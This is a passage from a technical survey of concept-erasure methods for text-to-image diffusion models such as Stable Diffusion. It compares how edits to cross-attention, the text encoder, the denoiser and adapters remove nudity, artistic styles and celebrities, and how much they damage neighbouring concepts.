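After attention has averaged the values, an output matrix $W_o$ converts the result into image features. Attention weights vary with the image, but the combined matrix $W_oW_v$ is fixed, so one can study how it turns text into visual features without generating an image. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do this for each attention head with a singular value decomposition:

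$$W_oW_v=\sum_i \sigma_i\,w_iu_i^\top .$$

Each component responds to a direction $u_i$ in the text vectors and adds features along $w_i$ to the image, with strength $\sigma_i$. To find the components that matter for Van Gogh's style, the researchers averaged the token vectors of "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and of "a mountain". If these averages are $\bar c_1$ and $\bar c_0$, the score of component $i$ is

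$$\sigma_i\,\big|u_i\cdot(\bar c_1-\bar c_0)\big| .$$

They ranked the components from all heads together and selected those with the highest scores.

With only the selected components active, Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated patterns in the style without the scene for artistic styles, and glowing outlines for neon light. For nudity, it generated complete human figures with some of their surroundings, so those components evidently contain much more than nudity. Removing the top 15 to 20% of nudity components produced clothed people, but also some empty scenes. Removing more than 30% could degrade images in general.

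The researchers also compared the nudity components in the two most responsive heads with all of CLIP's tokens. The closest matches included "nude", "topless", "nsfw" and some related words. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the researchers had selected the components for their response to the difference between prompts with and without nudity, then used them to reconstruct that same difference. An equal number of randomly chosen components would provide a useful baseline.

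Related styles share some components. When Bae and colleagues compared the top 10% of components for several concepts, most pairs had little in common, but Van Gogh and Monet overlapped. If $S$ is the set of components removed to erase Van Gogh, the contribution of any other text vector $x$ changes by

$$-\sum_{i\in S}\sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot x)\,w_i .$$

Removing the shared components therefore also removes some of what the model uses to draw in Monet's style. The selection doesn't account for how strongly other concepts use a component, whereas CARE adjusts its direction to do so.

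Bae and colleagues tested the method for erasure by setting the top 20% of nudity components to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4. On a standard set of risky prompts, the share of images with detected nudity fell from 25.0% to 4.2%, compared with 8.1% for UCE and 4.2% for RECE. On one set of prompts designed to bring the concept back, the share fell from 97.9% to 41.1%, compared with 10.5% for RECE.

They measured preservation only with ordinary COCO captions, and the method's balance between erasure and CLIP score was competitive with that of other methods. They did not test whether removing a concept's components spares related concepts. The overlap between Van Gogh's and Monet's components is a reason to expect some damage, but a shared component may contribute little to a recognisable Monet. Generating images in Monet's and Picasso's styles after removing Van Gogh's components would show how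 much the overlap matters.

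## Edits to the text encoder and to its output

Editing the text encoder changes the text vectors themselves, so one small edit can reach every cross-attention layer in the denoiser, whereas editing a key or value matrix changes only how one layer uses those vectors. Because every prompt passes through the same encoder, an edit to it can also change the vectors for words unrelated to the target concept. The extent of these side effects depends partly on how distinct the target's features are from those of other concepts where the edit is made.

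### Tracing a concept to a layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for the layers that matter with causal tracing, a method that researchers had already used to find where language models store facts. It compares three runs of the model on the same prompt:

- In the clean run, the model generates an image as usual.
- In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the input vectors of the words that name the concept, such as "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
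- In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy the activations of one layer from the clean run.

If the concept returns in the restored run, the layer counts as causal. The researchers repeated this for each layer with 1,344 prompts about objects, styles, colours and actions. They used CLIP to score how well each restored image matched its prompt, and used human ratings to help set the cut-off.

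In the U-Net, many layers passed the test, and which ones passed depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer restored the concept, and only at the last token of its name ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). This held for all four attributes, and also for the larger CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

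The timing of the repair may explain part of this result. Noise in "Gogh" spreads to the later tokens as the prompt passes through the encoder. A repair in the first layer comes before most of that spread, so the later layers can still pass the correct information to those tokens. A repair to the same token in the fifth layer doesn't remove the noise that has already reached the others. Causal tracing may therefore have found where a concept enters the rest of the prompt, which need not be where the model stores it.

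Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the test on newer models. They found no single causal site in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd, an image model that uses T5, and concluded that such a site appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. This would fit the timing explanation. T5 lets noise spread to earlier words as well as later ones, and repairing one encoder in SDXL may leave the noise in the other.

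In a different test, the follow-up study gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the concept and gave all the other layers the original prompt. Changing the prompt for two layers was enough to remove an artist's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In SDXL, it took three of the 70 layers. Causal tracing had found little role for most cross-attention layers. The two results are compatible because tracing tests whether one layer is sufficient to restore a concept, while the newer test checks whether certain layers are necessary for it.

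### Diff-QuickFix

Because the text encoder seemed to have a single causal site, Basu, Zhao and colleagues designed Diff-QuickFix to edit that site. For each token, a self-attention layer first computes a weighted mix of the values of the tokens it attends to. An output matrix $W$ then turns this mix into an update to the token's vector. Diff-QuickFix changes only $W$ in the first self-attention layer.

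Let $k_i$ be the mix at the last token of the target's name, and $v_i$ the output that the original matrix gives for the replacement, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". The new matrix $W'$ minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert W'k_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert_F^2 .$$

This is the least-squares problem that TIME solves for keys and values, and its exact solution has the same form, so a neighbour again moves in proportion to its inner product with the target. But the vectors here come from the first layer, where they probably reflect individual words more than meaning in context. "Van Gogh" and "Monet" may overlap less there than in the finished embedding. The rest of the encoder then processes the change, so the formula doesn't give the final effect on the text vectors.

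The edit takes less than a second. When Basu and colleagues applied it to any of the other eleven self-attention layers, the target still appeared in the images. To check for spillover, they erased each of ten concepts in turn and tested the other nine. The CLIP scores hardly changed, but few of the concepts were closely related. The set included related pairs, such as Van Gogh and Monet or "cat" and "Grumpy Cat", but also unrelated concepts such as Snoopy and the robot R2D2.

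The edit worked less well when a prompt only implied the target. The prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style. After the researchers mapped "Eiffel Tower" to "Taj Mahal", the tower still appeared in views of Paris.

### Many concepts share the first layer

An edit to the only layer that passes the tracing test may affect more than one concept. This layer was causal for objects, styles, colours and actions, and its weights process every word of every prompt.

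In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) showed how much damage an edit to the text encoder can do. They used Diff-QuickFix to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion, and also tried a stronger variant that trained the encoder's first block (a self-attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer) to produce random vectors for words about nudity. The table shows the share of risky prompts that still produced nudity, and the effect on 1,000 ordinary COCO captions.

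| Edit | Images with nudity (%) | CLIP score, COCO | LPIPS, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.81 | 0.310 | – |
| Diff-QuickFix | 7.09 | 0.273 | 0.34 |
| Random vectors in the first block | 0.75 | 0.187 | 0.60 |

The stronger edit removed almost all nudity, but the images no longer matched their captions well. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the kind of information that early layers hold. They cite earlier work in which the first layers of a text encoder produced a loose collection of partial features, which the last layers combined into complete concepts. Many concepts share these early features, so an edit that scrambles them for one concept also harms others.

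Diff-QuickFix damaged other concepts much less when the target was a style or an object than when it was nudity. According to Lee and colleagues, nudity is harder because it is more abstract and depends on several cues, such as posture and how much skin is visible. The choice of target terms may also have contributed. Their list for nudity included "bare", "exposed" and "stripped", which have many uses unrelated to nudity, and each extra term gives the edit another direction to suppress.

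In a larger test with 10,000 captions, Diff-QuickFix made pictures follow their captions less closely, though the pictures as a group still looked normal. The CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.289, lower than UCE's 0.306, but the FID was 6.96, better than UCE's 9.77. This is plausible for an edit that changes the text vectors but not the denoiser.

### Setting the objective at the last block

Lee and colleagues' own method, High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM), still changes only the first block, but it measures success at the last one. Let $h_t$ be the last block's output at token position $t$, and let $r_t$ be a random vector of length 1. For prompts about the target, training minimises

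$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-s\,r_t\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of positions and $s$ sets the strength. Gradients pass back through the frozen blocks to the first block, the only one that training can change. A second version replaces the random vectors with the last block's output for a broader concept, such as "painting". For nudity, which has no obvious replacement, it takes the output for a nudity prompt and subtracts the average difference between prompts with and without nudity.

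To test the idea, the researchers always trained the first block but moved the objective to different places in the encoder. The table uses the version with random vectors. "Attention" means the output matrix of a block's self-attention layer, and "feed-forward" the output of the layer that follows it.

| Where the objective applies | Images with nudity (%) | CLIP score, COCO | LPIPS, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
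| Block 1, feed-forward | 0.75 | 0.187 | 0.60 |
| Block 2, feed-forward | 0.32 | 0.187 | 0.45 |
| Block 2, attention | 3.65 | 0.258 | 0.38 |
| Block 4, attention | 3.76 | 0.275 | 0.34 |
| Block 12, feed-forward | 13.10 | 0.300 | 0.25 |
| Block 12, attention | 2.47 | 0.301 | 0.24 |

Moving the objective to the last block reduced the damage to ordinary captions in every comparison. It weakened erasure only for the feed-forward outputs, although Lee and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off in which early objectives erase more. For the attention outputs, the last block erased about as well as the early ones and preserved far more. The small differences in erasure between the attention rows could be chance, since repeated runs of the best setting left nudity in 2.0% to 3.3% of images.

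A late objective probably helps because it leaves training free to change the first block's output in any way that has the desired effect at the end, where the target is easier to tell apart from other concepts. The target's own early features still change a lot. When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style, they compared the 50 most active neurons for his name before and after the edit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was only 0.09 in the first block and 0.14 in the last. For the 50 other styles tested, the overlap stayed high in both blocks.

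HiRM has no retention term, and it pushes every token position away from its old output, including positions that hold unrelated information. Lee and colleagues name this as a limitation, and another of their experiments suggests that it matters. They took a model in which SPEED had edited the U-Net to erase 50 celebrities, and added a text encoder that HiRM had edited to erase nudity. Accuracy for the retained celebrities fell from 88.5% to 79.3%. The HiRM edit did not target celebrities, but it may have changed how the encoder represents people in general.

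### Training on pairs of prompts

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder on pairs of prompts. For each prompt that contains the target, a language model writes versions without it, such as changing "a topless woman in garden" to "a woman in summer dress in garden". A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell whether a token's vector came from a prompt with the target or one without it. The encoder learns to produce vectors that the discriminator can't tell apart, while a retention term keeps the vectors of the harmless prompts close to their original directions. For nudity, training uses 250 pairs and takes about five seconds.

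A short inequality supports this approach. Let $R_{\text{target}}$ be the probability that the edited model draws the target from prompts that ask for it, and $R_{\text{repl}}$ the probability that it does so from the harmless versions. Then

$$R_{\text{target}}\;\le\;R_{\text{repl}}+\tfrac12\,d,$$

where $d$ measures how well the best classifier can separate the two sets of text embeddings. It is 0 if no classifier can separate them and 2 if one can do so perfectly. The denoiser receives only these embeddings, so if they are the same for both kinds of prompt, it has no way to respond differently.

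The inequality limits how often the target concept appears but guarantees nothing about neighbouring concepts, and the retention term covers only the harmless versions of the training prompts.

In CLIP, "nude" also affects the vectors of later words, so TEA trains on every word, not only those that name the target. When Farashah and colleagues restricted the training to the target's own words, images for ordinary captions degraded slightly less, with a CLIP score of 30.88 instead of 30.65 and an FID of 42.9 instead of 46.5. But prompts from MMA, a collection designed to bring nudity back, succeeded 28.3% of the time instead of 1.2%. More thorough erasure therefore caused slightly more spillover, because it required training on words that also occur in harmless prompts.

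The researchers also erased Van Gogh's style and measured how much the images changed, which the table reports as LPIPS. A good method has a high LPIPS for Van Gogh and a low one for other artists.

| Model | Method | LPIPS, Van Gogh | LPIPS, other artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | UCE | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | ESD | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | SAFREE | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| | TEA | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SAFREE | 0.41 | 0.49 |
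| | TEA | 0.46 | 0.26 |

TEA changed Van Gogh's images as much as ESD did, but changed other artists' images less. UCE changed the other artists' images least, but it also changed Van Gogh's much less. With celebrities, TEA's side effects grew slowly with the number of targets. Accuracy for 100 retained celebrities was 89.8% with the original model, 89.7% after one erasure and 82.6% after ten. A face-recognition program identified the erased celebrities in fewer than 1% of images.

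Farashah and colleagues also checked whether the encoder had merged nudity prompts with everything else. A simple classifier could still separate them from unrelated COCO captions almost perfectly. This result rules out a general collapse, but it doesn't measure how far the caption embeddings moved.

### Training on a few images

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, need neither a replacement for the target concept nor a list of concepts to retain. They add noise to four real images of the target and have the frozen denoiser predict that noise, given a caption that names the target. They then train the text encoder to make the prediction worse, the reverse of ordinary training. To limit the damage to other concepts, they stop after four or five passes through the images, which take less than ten seconds in total.

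The erased concept tends to turn into something similar. Snoopy became an ordinary dog, and Grumpy Cat became an ordinary cat. The table gives CLIP scores after "Eiffel Tower" was erased.

| Concept | Unedited | ESD-x | UCE | SPM | Few-shot unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 0.256 | 0.111 | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.212 |
| Tokyo Tower | 0.283 | 0.177 | 0.241 | 0.277 | 0.262 |
| Triumphal arch | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.284 | 0.283 | 0.281 |

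Every method affected Tokyo Tower, which resembles the Eiffel Tower in shape and shares a word with it, more than the arch. SPM did better than few-shot unlearning on all three scores. But Fuchi and Takagi argue that a lower score for the target isn't necessarily better. After ESD-x, the prompt produced images unrelated to the Eiffel Tower, whereas their few-shot method still produced a tower of some kind.

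They also question using the original model as the standard for other concepts. They think the fairest comparison would be a model trained from scratch without the target. A model trained without the Eiffel Tower might also draw Tokyo Tower differently, so part of the measured spillover could be an unavoidable result of removing the target. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this comparison for CLIP, because its training data are not public.

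Few-shot unlearning changes all the encoder's feed-forward layers and its last self-attention layer. Fuchi and Takagi varied which parameters they trained and found signs that the encoder stores knowledge mainly in the feed-forward layers. Basu, Zhao and colleagues had instead pointed to the first self-attention layer. The disagreement may come from the methods, because an edit can block a concept at any point that the concept's information must pass through, even if the concept isn't stored there.

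### Projecting the target out at run time

SAFREE leaves the encoder's weights alone and projects an unwanted concept out of a prompt's embedding when it detects one. If the columns of $U$ are the directions of the target's subspace, as before, the basic operation changes a text vector $x$ to

$$x'=x-UU^\top x .$$

This removes the component of $x$ that lies in the target's subspace, whether or not $x$ refers to the target. Only the detection step, which decides when to intervene, can protect neighbouring concepts.

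The detection step seems to work well for prompts unrelated to the target. In Lee and colleagues' tests, SAFREE reduced the share of risky prompts that produced nudity from 17.8% to 0.6%, while the CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 0.315 to 0.312. But when Farashah and colleagues used SAFREE to erase Van Gogh in Stable Diffusion 3.5, images for other artists changed more than his did, as measured by LPIPS. Prompts for two painters share most of their wording, so both may trigger the intervention, and the projection may then remove features common to many paintings. LPIPS doesn't distinguish the loss of an artist's style from other changes to the image.

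### Giving back what neighbours need

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* adds explicit protection for neighbouring concepts to this kind of projection. Its method, NLCE, has three training-free stages.

The first stage edits the text information that cross-attention reads. The method builds a matrix $P_F$ that projects a vector onto the target's subspace, with more weight on the directions that matter most. It then searches a large pool of concepts, such as Wikipedia titles, for names with embeddings similar to the target's. It discards abstract and obscure ones, ranks the rest by CLIP's visual similarity, and builds a second projection $P_N$ from the result. The two combine into

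$$P=I-\beta P_F+\gamma P_NP_F .$$

$P$ removes the part of a text vector that lies in the target's subspace, then adds back whatever that part shares with the neighbours. NLCE multiplies the key and value matrices by $P$, so this stage is partly an edit to cross-attention.

The vectors from the earlier Snoopy and Mickey example show what the extra term does. The target is $(1,1,0)$, its only neighbour is $(1,0,1)$, and $\beta=\gamma=1$. Plain projection turns the neighbour into $(0.5,\,-0.5,\,1)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original. With the extra term, the neighbour becomes $(0.75,\,-0.5,\,1.25)$, and the similarity rises to 0.92. The target becomes $(0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$, which points in the same direction as the original neighbour. This may be why NLCE's erased concepts often turn into similar ones. After NLCE erased "Alpine sea holly", a spiky blue flower, a classifier labelled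 the images as Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy.

The second stage searches the image for traces of the target. At each denoising step, the model makes a trial pass, and NLCE adds up the attention from each image position to words that still have a large component in the target's subspace. In a second pass, NLCE reduces the attention to those words at positions where the total is high. The third stage sets the image features to zero at positions where the total exceeds a threshold.

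The tests used 34 kinds of flower and 94 breeds of dog, many of them hard to tell apart. Each pair of numbers gives the percent accuracy for the erased class and then for the other classes. GLoCE adds small modules to the denoiser that switch on only where the target appears.

| Method | Alpine sea holly | Camellia | Chesapeake Bay retriever | Bluetick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
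| UCE | 0 / 62 | 32 / 58 | 4 / 49 | 0 / 57 |
| RECE | 0 / 65 | 0 / 70 | 0 / 61 | 0 / 73 |
| AdaVD | 0 / 71 | 60 / 70 | 0 / 61 | 0 / 61 |
| GLoCE | 32 / 79 | 92 / 79 | 84 / 74 | 28 / 74 |
| NLCE | 0 / 82 | 12 / 84 | 16 / 79 | 0 / 76 |

NLCE kept the most accuracy on the other classes in all four tests, but it still lost between 16% and 24% of those classes' accuracy. It also erased the camellia and the retriever less thoroughly than RECE did.

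Some of that loss may be chance. GLoCE left 92% of camellias recognisable, so it can hardly have changed the model much, yet accuracy on the other flowers fell to 79%. The unedited model's perfect scores suggest that the tests included only images it had got right, in which case any change to those images could lower the score but not raise it. Running the unedited model again with different starting noise would show how much accuracy is lost without any erasure.

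NLCE's advantage was much larger when it erased ten classes together.

| Method | Ten dog breeds (%) | Other breeds (%) | Ten flowers (%) | Other flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4 | 10 | 10 | 23 |
| RECE | 2 | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| AdaVD | 34 | 60 | 42 | 69 |
| GLoCE | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
| NLCE | 27 | 92 | 24 | 92 |

NLCE preserved other breeds better after ten erasures than after one, perhaps because prompts for unlisted breeds trigger no edit in the version for several targets. That version first checks which targets a prompt mentions or closely resembles, and applies only the operators for those. When the researchers raised $\gamma$, the strength of the neighbour term, from 0.8 to 1.2, accuracy for the other breeds stayed at exactly 91.90%, which supports this explanation. If the operators had been active for those prompts, the figure should have changed at least slightly.

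The neighbour term did matter for celebrities when a prompt named both the target and another person. Averaged over three targets, accuracy for the other person was 94% with $\gamma=1$, but 90% with 0.8 and 86% with 1.2. The search for neighbours sometimes returns poor matches. For "Alpine sea holly" it returned "Mount Sunflower", a hill in Kansas, and for the bluetick, a hunting dog, it returned the cartoon character Huckleberry Hound.

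## Fine-tuning the denoiser and adding adapters

Many erasure methods leave the text encoder unchanged and train the denoiser by gradient descent. Training can account for the whole image-generation process, but no simple formula gives its final effect on other concepts. A developer can change the denoiser's weights or attach small modules to it. A module can include a gate like AdaVD's that switches the module off for unrelated prompts.

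### ESD's objective and its two variants

Gandikota and colleagues derive ESD from a simple aim: the better an image $x$ matches the concept $c$, the less often the new model should produce it. In terms of the original model's probabilities $P$,

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$. A diffusion model's noise prediction corresponds to the gradient of a log-probability, so the same relation holds between noise predictions and leads to the training loss

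$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+\eta\,[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)]\big\rVert^2 .$$

Each of the 1,000 training steps starts from a partly denoised image that the model being trained has generated from the concept's name. The frozen original model predicts the noise twice, with and without the name, and the step adjusts the trained model's weights to bring its own prediction closer to the combination in the formula. The loss has no term for retaining other concepts.

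ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. Lu and colleagues tested both on ten everyday classes. After ESD-x, CLIP still recognised the target in 27% of images, its synonyms in 32% and the nine other classes in 97%. ESD-u erased more of the target and its synonyms but damaged the other classes more.

The difference is larger with many erased concepts. When Lee and colleagues erased 100 artistic styles, celebrities were still recognisable in most images with ESD-x but in only 29% with ESD-u. The celebrity prompts didn't contain the artists' names, so editing cross-attention affected them less. The edit still badly damaged other styles, whose prompts closely resembled those for the erased styles.

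### How training on one prompt changes others

The reason lies in how gradient descent changes a weight matrix. Suppose a matrix $W$ receives the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_m$ during a training step, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $Wx_i$. A step with learning rate $\mu$ changes the matrix by $-\mu\sum_i g_ix_i^\top$, so its output for any other vector $x$ changes by

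$$-\mu\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

For a key or value matrix, the $x_i$ are the text vectors of the training prompt, so a neighbour moves in proportion to its inner products with them, as in TIME's closed-form edit.

With ordinary gradient descent and a single training prompt, this holds throughout training, because the frozen text encoder supplies the same vectors at every step. A word whose vector is at right angles to all of them would keep its original key and value. But ESD uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, so even that word's key and value can change.

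The training prompt also includes the start token, which every other prompt shares. ESD's loss doesn't keep this token's value fixed, so training on "Van Gogh" could slightly alter images of anything.

In the layers that ESD-u trains, the $x_i$ are image features instead of text vectors. The edit's spread therefore depends on how similar two partly denoised images are, regardless of their prompts. A landscape by another painter can share many features with a Van Gogh, which would explain why ESD-u affects other artists' work.

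### Adaptive Guided Erasure

Bui and colleagues had found that a closely related replacement does less damage than the empty prompt, so their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for one while it trains. For a target $c$ and a possible replacement $a$, it solves

$$\min_{\text{weights}}\;\max_{a}\;\Big[\lVert\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c)-\epsilon(a)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_{\text{new}}(a)-\epsilon(a)\rVert^2\Big].$$

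Training alternates between picking the replacement with the largest total loss and updating the weights to reduce that loss. The first term of the loss favours a replacement that the model draws differently from the target, which rules out synonyms. The second favours a concept that the edit has damaged, which is likely to be a neighbour of the target because damage clusters there. The weight update must then repair that concept, so each replacement also serves as a retained concept.

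Trying every word at every step would take too long, so the method searches over mixtures of text embeddings. It learns a weight for each word in a vocabulary and uses the Gumbel-Softmax function, which lets a few words dominate the mixture.

The objective does not directly require the replacement to be close to the target. The first term alone would favour a distant concept, and the second is zero for every candidate until the weights change. The search can therefore choose a concept near the target only after some damage has occurred, and only if $\lambda$ is large enough.

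Bui and colleagues report that the method preserves other concepts almost perfectly when it erases objects, styles and nudity. Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, SELECT. In their example images, the baseline removed the targets, but some images of objects drifted in meaning or lost their recognisable structure.

### SELECT's sibling concepts

SELECT chooses the replacement before training. The candidates are siblings of the target, which belong to the same broader category but can't share its defining features. To replace a cat, SELECT might choose another small animal, but not a kitten.

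Zhang and colleagues first compared five kinds of replacement on ten target concepts. Replacements that overlapped with the target did little damage to other concepts but erased the target poorly. Distant replacements erased it well but did the most damage, both to close neighbours and to concepts in general. Siblings of the target gave the best balance on average, which agrees with Bui and colleagues' results.

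The method has three steps:

1. A language model proposes siblings of the target.
2. A second language model, which fills in missing words, estimates how strongly each sibling $a$ shares the target's associations. SELECT keeps the siblings with the lowest ratio $U(a,c)=S(a,c)/S(c,c)$, where $S(a,c)$ is the average probability of the target's associated words in sentences about $a$. With "blood" as the target, this should exclude siblings that also suggest wounds or red stains.
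3. SELECT puts each remaining sibling into prompts in place of the target and measures how natural the results are. The most natural sibling becomes the replacement, and the next best join the retained concepts.

SELECT then passes the replacement and the list to an existing erasure method. The table shows CLIP's average accuracy, in percent, when SPEED erased nine objects and characters in separate runs.

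| Replacement | Target | Synonyms | Close neighbours | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9 | 49.5 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| General word, such as "sky" | 35.6 | 44.1 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| Chosen by SELECT | 0.5 | 7.6 | 92.5 | 97.0 |

SELECT made the erasure far more thorough, with slightly less damage to neighbours. The gain was especially large for "cat", which CLIP still recognised in 92% of images when the replacement was a general word and in none with SELECT. SPEED's formula may explain this, because it moves the target only part of the way to its replacement, and the fraction doesn't depend on the replacement chosen. Part of the way to "sky", the image may still look more like a cat than anything else, while the same fraction of the way to another animal may be enough to change the species.

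SELECT also retained siblings without bringing the target back, unlike the cat test in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. SELECT's screening may help, but the comparison changes both the replacement and the retained list, so it doesn't separate their effects.

For celebrities, the benefit depended on the erasure method. With SPEED, SELECT reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 24.2% to 12.7%, while recognition of the retained ones hardly changed (89.3% to 88.7%). With MACE, it reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 2.5% to 1.6%, but the reported combined scores imply that recognition of the retained ones fell from about 79% to 77%.

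### Why a low-rank module needs a gate

An adapter leaves the original matrix $W$ in place and adds a second path beside it. In the common low-rank form, LoRA, the second path is a product of two thin matrices $B$ and $D$:

$$y=Wx+BDx=Wx+\sum_{k=1}^{r} b_k\,(d_k\cdot x).$$

The module can shift outputs along the columns $b_k$ of $B$, and each row $d_k$ of $D$ determines how far a given input shifts the output along $b_k$. Since $BD$ is a matrix, adding the module is the same as replacing $W$ with $W+BD$. The module acts on every prompt, and has no effect on a vector only if the terms cancel or the vector is at right angles to every $d_k$. A small rank reduces the number of parameters in the module but doesn't limit its effect to the target concept.

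A gate multiplies the added term by a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt:

$$y=Wx+g\,BDx .$$

A gate makes the module's response nonlinear, so the limits on linear edits don't apply. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the target is $c=(1,0)$ and its neighbours are $x=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $y=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. Since $x+y=1.6\,c$, any linear edit that leaves both neighbours unchanged must leave the target unchanged too. A gate that opens only for vectors whose inner product with the target is above 0.9 lets the module change $c$ and leave both neighbours unchanged.

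However, the gate has to detect the target concept in every form that matters. If it does not open for a paraphrase, the original model generates the concept as before.

### SPM's one-dimensional adapters

*One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses rank-one adapters in its method, SPM. Each adapter adds $b\,(d\cdot x)$ to a layer's output, and all the adapters for one concept take up about 0.05% as much space as the model. Raising the rank to two, four or eight gave no consistent improvement.

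SPM trains the adapters with a loss like ESD's and adds a retention term. At each step it samples another concept $p$ and penalises any change in the model's noise prediction for it. The probability of sampling $p$ is proportional to

$$\big(1-|\cos(p,c)|\big)^{\alpha}.$$

This formula makes SPM sample distant concepts more often. With $\alpha=1$, it samples a concept with a similarity of 0.2 to the target four times as often as one with a similarity of 0.8. Lyu and colleagues chose the formula so that the erasure would also affect synonyms, but siblings are also close to the target, so they get little protection.

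A gate at run time has to provide the rest. For each target, SPM computes one gate value from the whole prompt:

$$g=\max\!\left(s,\;\frac{\text{number of the target's tokens in the prompt}}{\text{number of tokens in the target's name}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the similarity between CLIP's summary vectors for the prompt and the target. The second score is there because $s$ can be low even when a prompt names the target. For a long description of a night sky "in the style of Van Gogh", $s$ is only 0.46, but both tokens of the name are present, so $g=1$.

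The next table shows what the two protections contributed when SPM erased Mickey from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unedited model's CLIP score for Mickey was 71.9 on SPM's scale.

| Protection | CLIP score, Mickey | FID, Snoopy | FID, legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 103.5 | 60.6 |
| Retention term | 53.7 | 50.3 | 27.3 |
| Gate | 54.1 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| Both | 63.0 | 31.3 | 10.7 |

Each protection reduced the changes to other concepts by half or more, and combining them reduced the changes further. They also raised Mickey's score. Lyu and colleagues say that every version removed Mickey and that the scores differed because of other parts of the images, such as the background. The formula doesn't explain why the gate would affect those images, since a prompt that contains "Mickey" should open it fully.

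A developer can install adapters for several concepts together, but their side effects accumulate. The table gives the FID for two concepts that were not targets.

| Erased | Pikachu, ESD | Pikachu, SPM | Legislator, ESD | Legislator, SPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 72.2 | 18.6 | 55.2 | 7.4 |
| Snoopy and Mickey | 114.3 | 26.7 | 64.7 | 16.0 |
| Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob | 137.2 | 33.2 | 74.0 | 20.7 |

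SPM changed both concepts much less than ESD did, but its FID for "legislator" nearly tripled when the number of targets rose from one to three. The gate rarely closes completely because CLIP gives even unrelated texts some similarity, so every installed adapter can contribute a little to every image.

Artistic styles changed more than cartoon characters, as in other tests. After SPM erased Van Gogh's style, the FIDs for Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio ranged from 35 to 62, compared with 91 to 124 for ESD. CLIP scores for those four styles fell by no more than two points, so the images still matched their prompts about as well as before.

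SPM could also remove a single painting. When it targeted "The Starry Night", the new images of that painting scored 0.09 for similarity to the original model's, where 1 means identical. Images of Van Gogh's "Café Terrace at Night" scored 0.87, and those of his "Sunflowers" scored 0.84.

Adapters trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked, without further training, in models derived from it. Each adapter adds about 0.15 seconds to the three seconds it takes to generate an image, so using twenty doubles the time.

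### MACE's modules and their fusion

After its closed-form refinement, MACE trains one LoRA module per target to remove the information in the name itself. Lu and colleagues generate eight images of the target, mark the region where it appears, and train the module for 50 steps to reduce the attention that this region gives to the target's tokens. If $A_l^i$ is the attention map of token $i$ in layer $l$ and $M$ is the marked region, the loss is

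$$\sum_{l}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{target}}\lVert A_l^i\odot M\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two maps position by position.

Training concentrates on the later denoising steps, when a person's identity appears. Early in the process, a portrait is only a vague face that could become anyone, and Lu and colleagues reason that changing the early predictions for "Bill Clinton" could affect everyone called Bill. The choice of steps affects only what the module learns, and the finished module still acts at every step.

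MACE then combines the modules. A weighted sum of them would let every module respond to every prompt. Lu and colleagues instead compute a single matrix $W^*$ that imitates each module $\Delta_i$ on its own target's text vectors and the original matrix on retained text:

$$\min_{W^*}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lVert W^*e_{ij}-(W'+\Delta_i)e_{ij}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\lVert W^*e_j^p-We_j^p\rVert^2 .$$

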